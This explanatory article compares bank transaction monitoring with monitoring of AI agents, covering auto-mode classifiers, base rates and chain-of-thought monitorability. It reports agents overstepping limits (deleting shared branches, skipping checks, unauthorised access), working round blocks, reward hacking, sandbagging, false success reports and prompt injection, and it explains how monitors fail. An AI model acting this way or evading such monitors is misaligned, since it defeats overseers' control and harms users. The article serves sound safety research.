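# Combining intent and action signals when monitoring autonomous AI agents: lessons from bank transaction monitoring

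## How do banks and AI developers watch for harmful behavior?

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful money. Governments require banks to watch for it, and banks do so largely through transaction monitoring, in which software checks customers' payments against a set of rules and staff review the payments it flags. AI developers have begun to build similar monitoring for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. An agent may delete the wrong data or publish a secret because it misread its task, went further than its user wanted, or followed malicious instructions that someone planted in a web page, or conceivably because it has aims of its own. Developers therefore use a monitor, which may be a rule, a second model or a person, to examine the agent's behavior and decide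 whether to raise an alert or block an action.

Banks have decades of practice in deciding what deserves an alert, but they decide almost entirely from what their customers do. AI developers can often also read the user's request and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Banks have rarely had to decide how much weight to give this kind of evidence about intent.

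### One transaction in a bank

US law requires banks to report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not. Launderers usually respond by splitting large sums into smaller ones that stay under the limit, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023). *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (Weber, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple hypothetical example of a payment suspiciously close to the limit, a $9,500 transaction in an account at a US bank.

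Automated monitoring systems can take data on deposits, withdrawals, transfers and cash-machine transactions straight from the bank's core processing system, according to the manual that US examiners use, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. (The FFIEC is the council of US bank regulators, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main law against money laundering.) The system then runs the data through the bank's scenarios, which are detection rules that each use conditions and thresholds to find one pattern of suspicious activity. One scenario might flag cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another might flag cash transactions of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. A scenario that flags only daily cash above $10,000 will miss people who deliberately stay below that amount.

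In the invented case, a near-miss rule flags the $9,500 and sends it to a reviewer as an alert. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) reports a two-year study of this stage at a European bank that runs its transactions through 70 to 100 scenarios. Alerts arrive in batches. Coordinators estimate how many people each batch needs and assign the alerts by scenario and urgency. Investigators work through their lists, often in teams that specialize in one type of scenario.

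The first reviewer looks for an ordinary explanation, since an inheritance or the sale of a house can also trigger a rule. For the $9,500 alert, the reviewer opens the customer's file and finds that the account belongs to a US senator. It has received money from an account in the Bahamas and $4,000 from a company that does not appear in a quick web search. The rule did not include any of this information. The reviewer escalates the alert. At the European bank, it would go to a more advanced team, which may combine several alerts into a single case.

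If a review concludes that the activity is suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. A US bank has 30 calendar days from that conclusion to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The bank need not confirm that a crime took place, since investigating is law enforcement's job.

All of this happens after the money has moved, sometimes weeks after. Banks use separate checks to stop some payments immediately, such as those that match a sanctions list. The bank usually doesn't find out whether it was right, either. Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks receive little feedback on the reports they file, so even a filed report is weak evidence that the original alert was correct.

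### One action by an agent

An agent acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a command to run, and ordinary software carries it out. A developer can insert a check between the request and its execution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check in detail. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and auto mode lets it work without asking the user to approve each step.

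One of the incidents behind the design began when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." Branches are parallel versions of a codebase, some on the user's own machine and some on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

Auto mode would first check that call against fixed rules, which allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading and searching files, or editing inside the project folder, where version control makes changes easy to review. A deletion on a shared server does not qualify, so it goes to a classifier, a second model that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. It reasons at length only if this first pass flags the action, checking it against a list of block rules,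 then exceptions, then what the user has authorized. Here it would block the command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches.

The agent receives the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, the software brings in a person. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The permission prompts that auto mode replaced provided less human oversight than they appeared to. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also had a research vendor include one clearly dangerous command in the prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were probably less careful than they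 would have been with their own projects, but the gap is still large. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams.

### Before the action or after it

Developers also monitor agents after the fact, as banks do with payments. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, calls this offline monitoring in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. A model reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags suspicious activity, which human reviewers then assess. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about their offline monitoring.

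Anthropic's April 2026 risk report describes how the company monitors the agents its own staff use. Two monitors screen the agents' activity, both with access to the chain of thought. One examines only what the agent wrote and covers all staff traffic from the most common agent software. The other also examines the prompts, but only on a sample of traffic. Each flags around 1% of what it covers. A second stage discards familiar kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags, and summarizes the rest. Researchers review about 50 transcripts a week. This filtering can remove real problems. In two incidents, an agent inadvertently mass-deleted computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage prioritizes more serious risks.

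Review after the event allows more time and draws on more context. A step that looks innocent alone may look different after the next twenty. But later review protects only against harm that can be reversed, or that is small enough to accept in exchange for learning from it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, because an outside partner's test environment had mistakenly been left open to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that for evaluations the company had generally relied on automated review of a sample of transcripts afterward. The company has since added a classifier to its own evaluations that detects an attempted escape in real time, blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

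### Why most alerts are false

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful items that raise no alert, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that do. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for the auto mode classifier. In use, the numbers of misses and false alarms also depend on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

Suppose that one million actions reach the classifier and that 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. At Anthropic's measured rates the counts would be roughly these:

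| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 4,083 | 995,917 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be harmful. Here it is 83 out of 4,083, or about 2%. The monitor catches five harmful actions in six and troubles only one harmless action in 250, and still some 98% of its alerts are false, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. With b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

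precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When harm is this rare, lowering the miss rate barely improves precision. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise precision only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, a nearly fiftyfold reduction. If one action in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier's precision would be 68%.

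The base rate in the table is an assumption, but it has some basis. Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (stretches of model output). It gave the same ceiling for a later model, Mythos 5.1. Both figures include only what the monitoring caught, and plain mistakes by agents may well be more common. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 real actions, about nine of which were missed. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and precision stays near 2% across that range.

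Banks face the same base-rate problem, and Gerlings and Constantiou put the share of false alerts across the sector at over 90%. A false alert at a bank takes up an investigator's time, whereas a false block in auto mode usually just makes the agent retry once. Developers can therefore accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but only up to a point. The classifier's quick first pass, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. At the base rate in the table, about one alert in 900 would be genuine.

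### Evidence of harm and evidence of intent

A bank knows who its customer is and what the customer said the account was for. Beyond that, it has to infer purpose from the payments. Under US rules, a bank should consider the possible purpose of a transaction before reporting it as unexplained, but the reviewer doesn't see the customer's instructions or private thoughts. To some extent the bank can do without them because, as Jensen and Iosifidis point out, any dealing with criminal proceeds practically counts as laundering from the bank's side, regardless of intent.

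Whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user intended. Deleting branches from a shared server is routine if the user asked for it, but seriously harmful if the user only wanted some local tidying. Anthropic tested a version of its classifier that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version the company tested, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined from the version that did receive the messages, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as permission. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history.

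Harmful intent can also be visible when an agent's actions look harmless. An agent might write out a plan to deceive its user and then take a first step that looks routine. A monitor that judges only actions would have nothing to flag.

In a study of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade each session twice, once for the severity of the harm and once for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Grading the two separately is useful, but someone still has to decide when an alert should require evidence of harm, of intent, or of both. For example, they have to decide whether a destructive action that the user clearly requested deserves an alert, and whether an unauthorized action that did no damage does.

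## What counts as an action signal or an intent signal?

An action signal is evidence drawn from what an action does, and an intent signal is evidence about its purpose. The two are easy to tell apart when an agent deletes shared branches, because the command shows what will be deleted and the user's message shows what the user wanted. They are harder to separate in some rules that appear to concern only actions but also depend on whose files the agent touches and what the user said about them. "Intent" can also refer to the intent of the agent, the user, or a stranger who planted an instruction.

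### What an action does

Five properties of an action matter most to a monitor: its effect, reach, reversibility, privilege and destination.

An action's effect is what it directly does and how harmful that is in itself. A $500,000 transfer, for example, can do more harm than a $500 one. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act under risk, separates effect from reach, which is the number of people, files or services the action touches. Sending a stolen password to a thousand people has the same effect as sending it to one, but a far greater reach. The framework also covers how heavily other systems depend on what the agent changes. Editing one configuration file touches very little, but every program that loads the file may fail.

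An action can be reversible technically but not in practice. For example, an agent that publishes a password can delete the post, but it can't retrieve the copies other people have made.

Privilege concerns what an action makes possible later. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades agents' actions, applies the term to any action that gives another party standing access or otherwise expands capability. Such an action may do no immediate damage, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts creating sub-agents and granting credentials to another agent at the high-risk end of its twelve classes of action because they amplify what the agent can do. By this ordering, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's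 risk considerably.

An action's destination is where its data or changes end up. A monitor often can't determine from the command alone whether that place belongs to the user, so someone has to list the places that do. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode by default trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the remote repositories already linked to it. A company's own cloud storage counts as external until someone lists it.

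A tool's name is a poor guide to any of these properties. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) assigns a risk tier to each whole tool call, including its arguments, so a delete command with a narrow filter can fall into a different tier from the same command with no filter. Drafting an email is a minor, reversible change, while sending one to an outsider is not. Similarly, if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, auto mode's classifier evaluates the program, and it treats a chain of joined commands as one action. Otherwise an agent could hide a dangerous step inside a harmless-looking one.

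Even so, a monitor can judge only the effects it can foresee. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode's default rules let an agent install any software package the project already lists. Such installations are routine, but the rules offer no protection if an attacker has tampered with a listed package, as happened to LiteLLM on the day auto mode launched. Neither the agent's purpose nor the user's request would have revealed the problem. Willison puts more trust in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections an agent can use, whatever it is trying to do.

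### The block rules in auto mode

Auto mode shipped with more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups. They list what one developer considers dangerous. The right-hand column below matches each group to the properties above. This matching is an interpretation, since Anthropic does not classify its rules that way.

| Group | Examples | Main action signals |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting shared history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Effect, reversibility, destination |
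| Degrade security posture | Disabling logging, installing keys that allow later access, changing the agent's own permissions | Privilege |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories, searching credential stores for usable tokens, sending data to a service the user never specified | Destination, privilege |
| Bypass review or affect others | Pushing directly to the main branch, deploying to production, modifying jobs the agent did not create | Reach |

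Several of these rules already include some evidence about authorization. A monitor needs the conversation to check whether the user specified a service, since the outgoing data can't show this, and the job's history to check whether the agent created a job. A monitor that sees only the current command can't apply either rule properly.

The list also depends on which risks are considered acceptable, and that changes over time. At launch, auto mode blocked pushes to a repository's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues. According to Anthropic's current guide, auto mode now allows these pushes by default, but the classifier still examines their contents and blocks any that would overwrite history or include a secret.

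Auto mode's current rules also differ in whether the user's intent can excuse a dangerous action. A "soft" rule, such as the ones against overwriting shared history and deploying to production, does not apply if the user has directly and specifically asked for the exact action. A "hard" rule applies whatever the user wanted. The only built-in hard rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending private data outside the trusted boundary.

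### Four kinds of evidence about intent

Developers can use four kinds of evidence about intent: the agent's stated reasoning, the user's authorization, the pattern of the agent's actions and the model's internal activity. Each helps answer a different question, and a monitor may have one without the others.

The agent's stated reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, or a misunderstanding, such as a belief that a shared database is a disposable test copy. But models don't always write down what drives their behavior, so reasoning that looks harmless doesn't prove that the agent's intent is harmless. The reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic withholds it from auto mode's classifier because an agent might produce a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had "implicitly approved" the action earlier.

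Authorization is evidence about the user. Auto mode's classifier treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, the user can authorize overwriting shared history only by naming the operation, as in "force-push this branch." A question such as "Can we fix this?" authorizes nothing. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job," and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. The user had authorized canceling a job, but perhaps not that one, which could have belonged to someone else.

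Evidence of the user's intent is often incomplete. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, lists ambiguous intent as one reason the classifier may let a risky action through. The evidence becomes misleading when agents delegate, because a sub-agent receives another agent's instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so everything it does can look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when an agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user requested. Authorization also shows only that the user permitted an action, and a user with criminal aims can explicitly authorize a crime.

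A monitor can also infer purpose from a pattern of actions. One of the default rules that Willison quotes allows read-only requests unless the transcript clearly shows the agent using them to scout for a forbidden action. In another incident from Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Programming agents routinely read configuration files, and only the sequence suggested that this one was looking for access it had not been given.

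Banks rely on this kind of inference because they have little else to go on. A single transaction can be hard to judge on its own, as Jensen and Iosifidis note, so a bank may assess the whole account or client instead. Patterns can also appear across many customers. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) tested whether launderers had learned the confidential alert thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. Launderers who knew a threshold would split larger payments to stay below it, leaving too many payments just below the threshold and too few above it. The method estimates how many payments should fall near a threshold by fitting a curve to payment sizes farther away, then compares that estimate with the actual count. In simulations with 250,000 payments, it detected splitting in most settings even when only 0.1% of payments were split. With 50,000 payments, it missed splitting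 at that rate but detected it at 0.5%. It found no sign of splitting in the bank's real data. A positive result would have shown only that some customers were avoiding the threshold, not which ones.

The model's internal activity is the least familiar of the four, and banks have no counterpart to it. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to recognize the activations that accompany a particular behavior, such as giving a deceptive answer. In principle, a probe could raise an alert even when the agent has written nothing suspicious. But a probe detects activations that resemble its training examples, so it may also flag an agent that is only reading about deception. A probe on the agent also can't show what the user permitted.

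### Structuring, a crime of purpose

Banking law prohibits some actions that are harmless in themselves and wrong only because of their purpose. The main example is structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Congress created the reporting requirement in 1970 and outlawed structuring in 1986.

Depositing $9,500 in cash is lawful, and so is doing it again the next week. Under section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, splitting a transaction is a crime only if the person does it "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. It can be a crime even if the money is legitimate. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

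The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned how much a prosecutor must prove about a defendant's state of mind. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino and later returned with $100,000 in cash to pay toward the debt. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. Banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought several cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

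Ratzlaf admitted that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it. He argued that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, because the law at the time punished only people who violated it "willfully." The Court agreed by five votes to four and reversed his conviction. The majority wrote that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious." A shopkeeper might bring in $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might make small deposits because they fear that a bank's report would attract burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

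After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of what defendants knew about the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994. Prosecutors must still prove that the person acted to evade the report, but they no longer have to prove that the person knew this was a crime.

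Ratzlaf's case involves several distinct things that are often grouped together as "intent". He knew about the control, he acted to avoid it, he may not have known that avoiding it was illegal, and he had some further reason for wanting to avoid it. A monitor can draw the same distinctions for an agent, often with better evidence than a bank has. When auto mode refuses an action, the transcript records the refusal, so the monitor can be sure that the agent was told about the boundary.

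The agent's next action after a refusal is harder to interpret. The refusal comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block, but the agent tries something different whether it obeys or not. Its purpose becomes visible only through an action signal, when the monitor compares the effects of the old and new actions. An agent that can't delete a shared folder has complied if it asks the user which files to remove instead, but if it writes a script that empties the folder one file at a time, it has done something close to structuring.

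### How much suspicion should an alert require?

Banks must report on much weaker evidence than a conviction requires. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* sets the test. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that one of three conditions holds:

- The funds come from illegal activity, or someone is trying to disguise funds that do.
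- Someone designed the transaction to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, which covers structuring.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

The phrase "has reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the relevant facts but failed to draw the obvious conclusion. The last condition goes further and requires only an oddity that the bank has examined and can't explain. The bank doesn't need a theory of what the customer was trying to do.

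Suspicion still needs some basis. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that receives these reports, stated jointly with other regulators that transactions near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require one. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer was avoiding the cash report. The regulators added that this does not restrict a bank's use of suitably tailored automated monitoring. A $9,500 deposit can therefore raise an alert even though it would not, without more, require a report. (The amounts may change. Treasury is considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).)

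Evidence of purpose builds up in stages. A pattern of payments is enough for an alert, and a suspicion that remains after review is enough for a report. Proof of purpose comes last, in court, after investigators with far greater powers than the bank have examined the case.

An alert about an agent should follow the same order. If the monitor had to establish a bad purpose before raising an alert, reviewers would see only the cases that least needed a review. Criminal law requires proof of purpose because a mistaken conviction can send someone to prison, whereas a mistaken alert takes up some of a reviewer's time. The bank's last reporting condition is a reasonable model for which alerts to escalate, namely those where the action does not fit the task and nothing in the transcript reasonably explains it. A developer should have evidence closer to the criminal standard before concluding that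 a model has harmful goals of its own and perhaps withdrawing it from use.

The comparison with bank monitoring is weaker for a monitor that blocks actions before they happen, because its alert is also the decision to block, and no reviewer first looks for an innocent explanation. This is a reason to require somewhat more evidence before blocking an action than before sending a finished one for review. But a false block in auto mode does little harm, while a missed harmful action may destroy a production database, so a developer would still have little reason to wait for proof of the agent's purpose.

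Structuring also differs from most of the actions on auto mode's block list because a split deposit does no harm apart from its purpose. A bank that ignored purpose would have no reason to object to it. Deleting a production database, by contrast, does the same damage whether the agent was malicious, careless or misinformed. A monitor therefore needs evidence of intent to recognize the scouting agent, whose individual steps are harmless, but needs it much less to recognize the destructive one.

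### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic designed auto mode around four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. An agent may also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. In its account of auto mode's design, Anthropic reported that it did not see this last cause in practice, although it tests every model for it before release.

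The table shows where each cause would likely leave a trace. It is based on the definitions and Anthropic's examples, not on measured frequencies.

| Cause | Agent's reasoning | User's authorization | Pattern of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | Reads like helpful problem-solving | Missing or too narrow | May show the agent working around obstacles |
| Honest mistake | May contain a false belief | May appear to cover the action | Usually ordinary |
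| Injected instructions | May treat the attacker's request as part of the task | Missing | May change direction after the agent reads outside content |
| Misaligned goals | May reveal the goal or conceal it | Usually missing, unless the agent keeps to permitted steps | May emerge only over many steps |

Overeagerness accounts for the best-documented incidents. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. In a separate case, an agent's software deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. None of this requires hostile reasoning, so a monitor that searched the agent's thoughts for malice would find only an attempt to finish the task.

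In a prompt injection, the malice is the attacker's. It may be plainly visible in the web page the agent read but absent from everything the agent wrote. The monitor may not need to find it. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation," and the agent obeys. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the file, because Anthropic withholds tool results to keep injected text away from it. The classifier can still block the transfer because the user never requested it.

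Only misaligned goals would give the agent itself bad intent, and an agent with that intent would also have the most reason to hide it. A rule that flags actions only when the reasoning is hostile would therefore miss overeagerness and honest mistakes, the two causes for which Anthropic had specific examples and for which it tuned the classifier. A rule that requires missing authorization would do much better, but it could still miss an honest mistake. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete a test database, and the agent might delete a shared one that it mistakes for the test copy. The reasoning is sincere and the request seems to cover the action, so the mistake is visible only in what the command actually affects.

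## Should a monitor read the agent's own reasoning?

When Anthropic reviews its staff's agents after the fact, its monitors read the chain of thought, but its auto mode classifier, which decides whether an action may run, never sees it. The reasoning can expose a bad plan behind an action that looks harmless, but the agent wrote it, so it may mislead the monitor. With or without the reasoning, a monitor needs the user's messages to judge whether the user authorized the action.

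### What the reasoning adds

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. An OpenAI model being trained to write code that passed a set of tests had found two shortcuts that worked almost everywhere: ending the program before all the tests had run, and making the test software skip them. The researchers could find both shortcuts afterward with a simple text search, so they knew which runs had cheated. They compared two monitors that both used GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one in training. One saw only the tool calls and final outputs, and the other also saw the chain of thought. The chain of thought helped most with the early exits, where it raised the catch rate from 40% to 93%.

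METR, an organization that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, ran a harder test in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). It gave agents an ordinary task, such as finding an election result on Wikipedia, and in some runs also a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. The monitors knew only about the ordinary task. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs, then measured how many of the successful side tasks the monitor caught.

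| Study | Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | OpenAI model in training | 60% | 95% | Precision 81% without reasoning, 77% with it |
| METR | GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | 5% of innocent runs |
| METR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 5% of innocent runs |

The slight drop in precision in the OpenAI test may not be real. The text search covered only the two shortcuts, so a correct alert about any other kind of cheating counted as false. METR's figures are the corrected ones from July 2026. METR first reported a gain of more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5. The gain for Claude may be small because the monitors were given only summaries of its reasoning, or because its actions already revealed what it was doing.

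Some of METR's side tasks also gave very little evidence to a monitor that saw only actions. For example, an agent can count the odd numbers in a list entirely in its reasoning and then write a single digit to a file. And a 5% false-alarm rate is high for everyday use. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught 80% of the harmful runs would raise more than 600 false alerts for each genuine one.

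An agent's reasoning matters most to a monitor when the agent deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, because the agent may take no suspicious action. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, identifies access to the reasoning as key to detecting sandbagging.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, ran a much broader comparison at OpenAI, with 13 evaluations and GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. They scored each monitor by multiplying its catch rate by the share of negative cases it correctly did not flag, which is (1 − m)(1 − f) for miss rate m and false-alarm rate f. Random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers scored well below those that saw only the chain of thought, and monitors that saw everything scored best.

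This ranking is weaker evidence about destructive actions than it looks. Many of the evaluations concern why a model gave an answer, such as whether a patient's own guess swayed the model's diagnosis, and the answer alone rarely shows that. But a monitor can see a command that deletes a database without reading the agent's reasoning. The monitors also raised many false alarms in several of the tests of misbehavior, and the researchers had not calibrated them on ordinary traffic.

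### Why auto mode withholds the reasoning

Auto mode withholds the agent's messages, and even its tool-call descriptions, from the classifier so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.

Anthropic tried other inputs before settling on this one. The classifier missed the least when given only tool calls, but it blocked actions that users had requested. When Anthropic instead added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the fuller transcript was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence.

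The comparison only weakly supports a general rule. Anthropic published no figures for the alternatives, and its test set contained only 52 overeager actions. The fuller version added both the agent's messages and the tool results, so either could have caused the drop. Most importantly, the test covered only one kind of harm. An overeager agent is trying to help, so its reasoning contains many justifications and little evidence of wrongdoing. A test with secret side tasks, like METR's, might well have favored the opposite design.

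Withholding text also deprives the classifier of useful evidence. If the user never named a particular computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding text protects against planted instructions. A separate probe checks the tool results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

There is direct evidence that reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor miss violations it would otherwise catch. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to behave in a particular way, such as complying with harmful requests, and then gave it written principles that demanded the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more elaborate justifications for doing so, which the researchers call motivated reasoning.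 As the monitor, they used the same model without this training. In a growing number of cases, it correctly flagged an answer when shown the answer alone but approved it when also shown the reasoning.

The effect nearly vanished with a more capable monitor, which accepted the misleading reasoning in at most two of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll caution that developers usually choose monitors much smaller than the models they watch, to save time and money. Their experiment used single answers rather than long agent tasks, but Anthropic thinks motivated reasoning contributed to a real incident, the unauthorized access it disclosed in July 2026. The models started with the information that their surroundings were simulated, and when they met evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. A monitor that accepted their reasoning could have made the same mistake.

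OpenAI made a similar choice for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate model that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this reviewer receives the tool results and the agent's visible updates, both of which Anthropic removes, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a test and approved 99.1% of real requests. The test cases were synthetic, so the 90.3% figure isn't comparable with auto mode's results on real incidents.

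A monitor can do well without reading the agent's reasoning when the harm is visible in the agent's actions. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that did not see the reasoning on 7,500 agent runs, half of which included a secret malicious task. Their best monitors caught an average of 85% to 87% of the harmful runs across false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%. But the researchers kept a harmful run only if an automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed the malicious task. That selection favors monitors that read actions, much as METR's counting tasks favor monitors that read the reasoning.

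### Does the reasoning show what drives the model?

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that adopts the hinted answer mentions the hint. Models sometimes leave it out.

A monitor can work even if the chain of thought is not completely faithful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, rather than a narrative of everything it computed. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The record is incomplete, but any monitor that knows this fact can follow the calculation. The monitor needs enough readable information to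 predict the behavior it is looking for, a property these researchers call monitorability.

Measuring it is difficult because nobody can observe which answers a hint actually caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model answers a question with four options. It follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, so it gives the hinted answer 85% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25). Without the hint it would give that answer 25% of the time. The hint really caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the hinted answers. The experiment, though, can establish only the difference between the two conditions:

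(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

The researchers therefore give a monitor a perfect score for catch rate if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers, even though it could miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused. This problem is smaller when the model would rarely give the hinted answer by chance, so they recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

How much the reasoning reveals also depends on the task. An agent may find it hard to carry out a complicated scheme without writing some of it down, but it can tell a simple lie without planning. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because the tools failed. Some models falsely reported success, and in some of these cases their reasoning contained no sign of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with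 users to please them. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions about what they had done. This helped the monitor, but less so when it saw only the model's reply without the reasoning behind it. The models' reasoning was evidently more candid than their replies to the user. This suggests a weakness in Codex, where the reviewer reads the agent's visible updates, which can sway its judgment, but not the reasoning that might contradict them.

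Most of these results come from 2025 models, and the reasoning of newer models may be harder to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, described the ability to monitor reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity". OpenAI has since found that its GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026).

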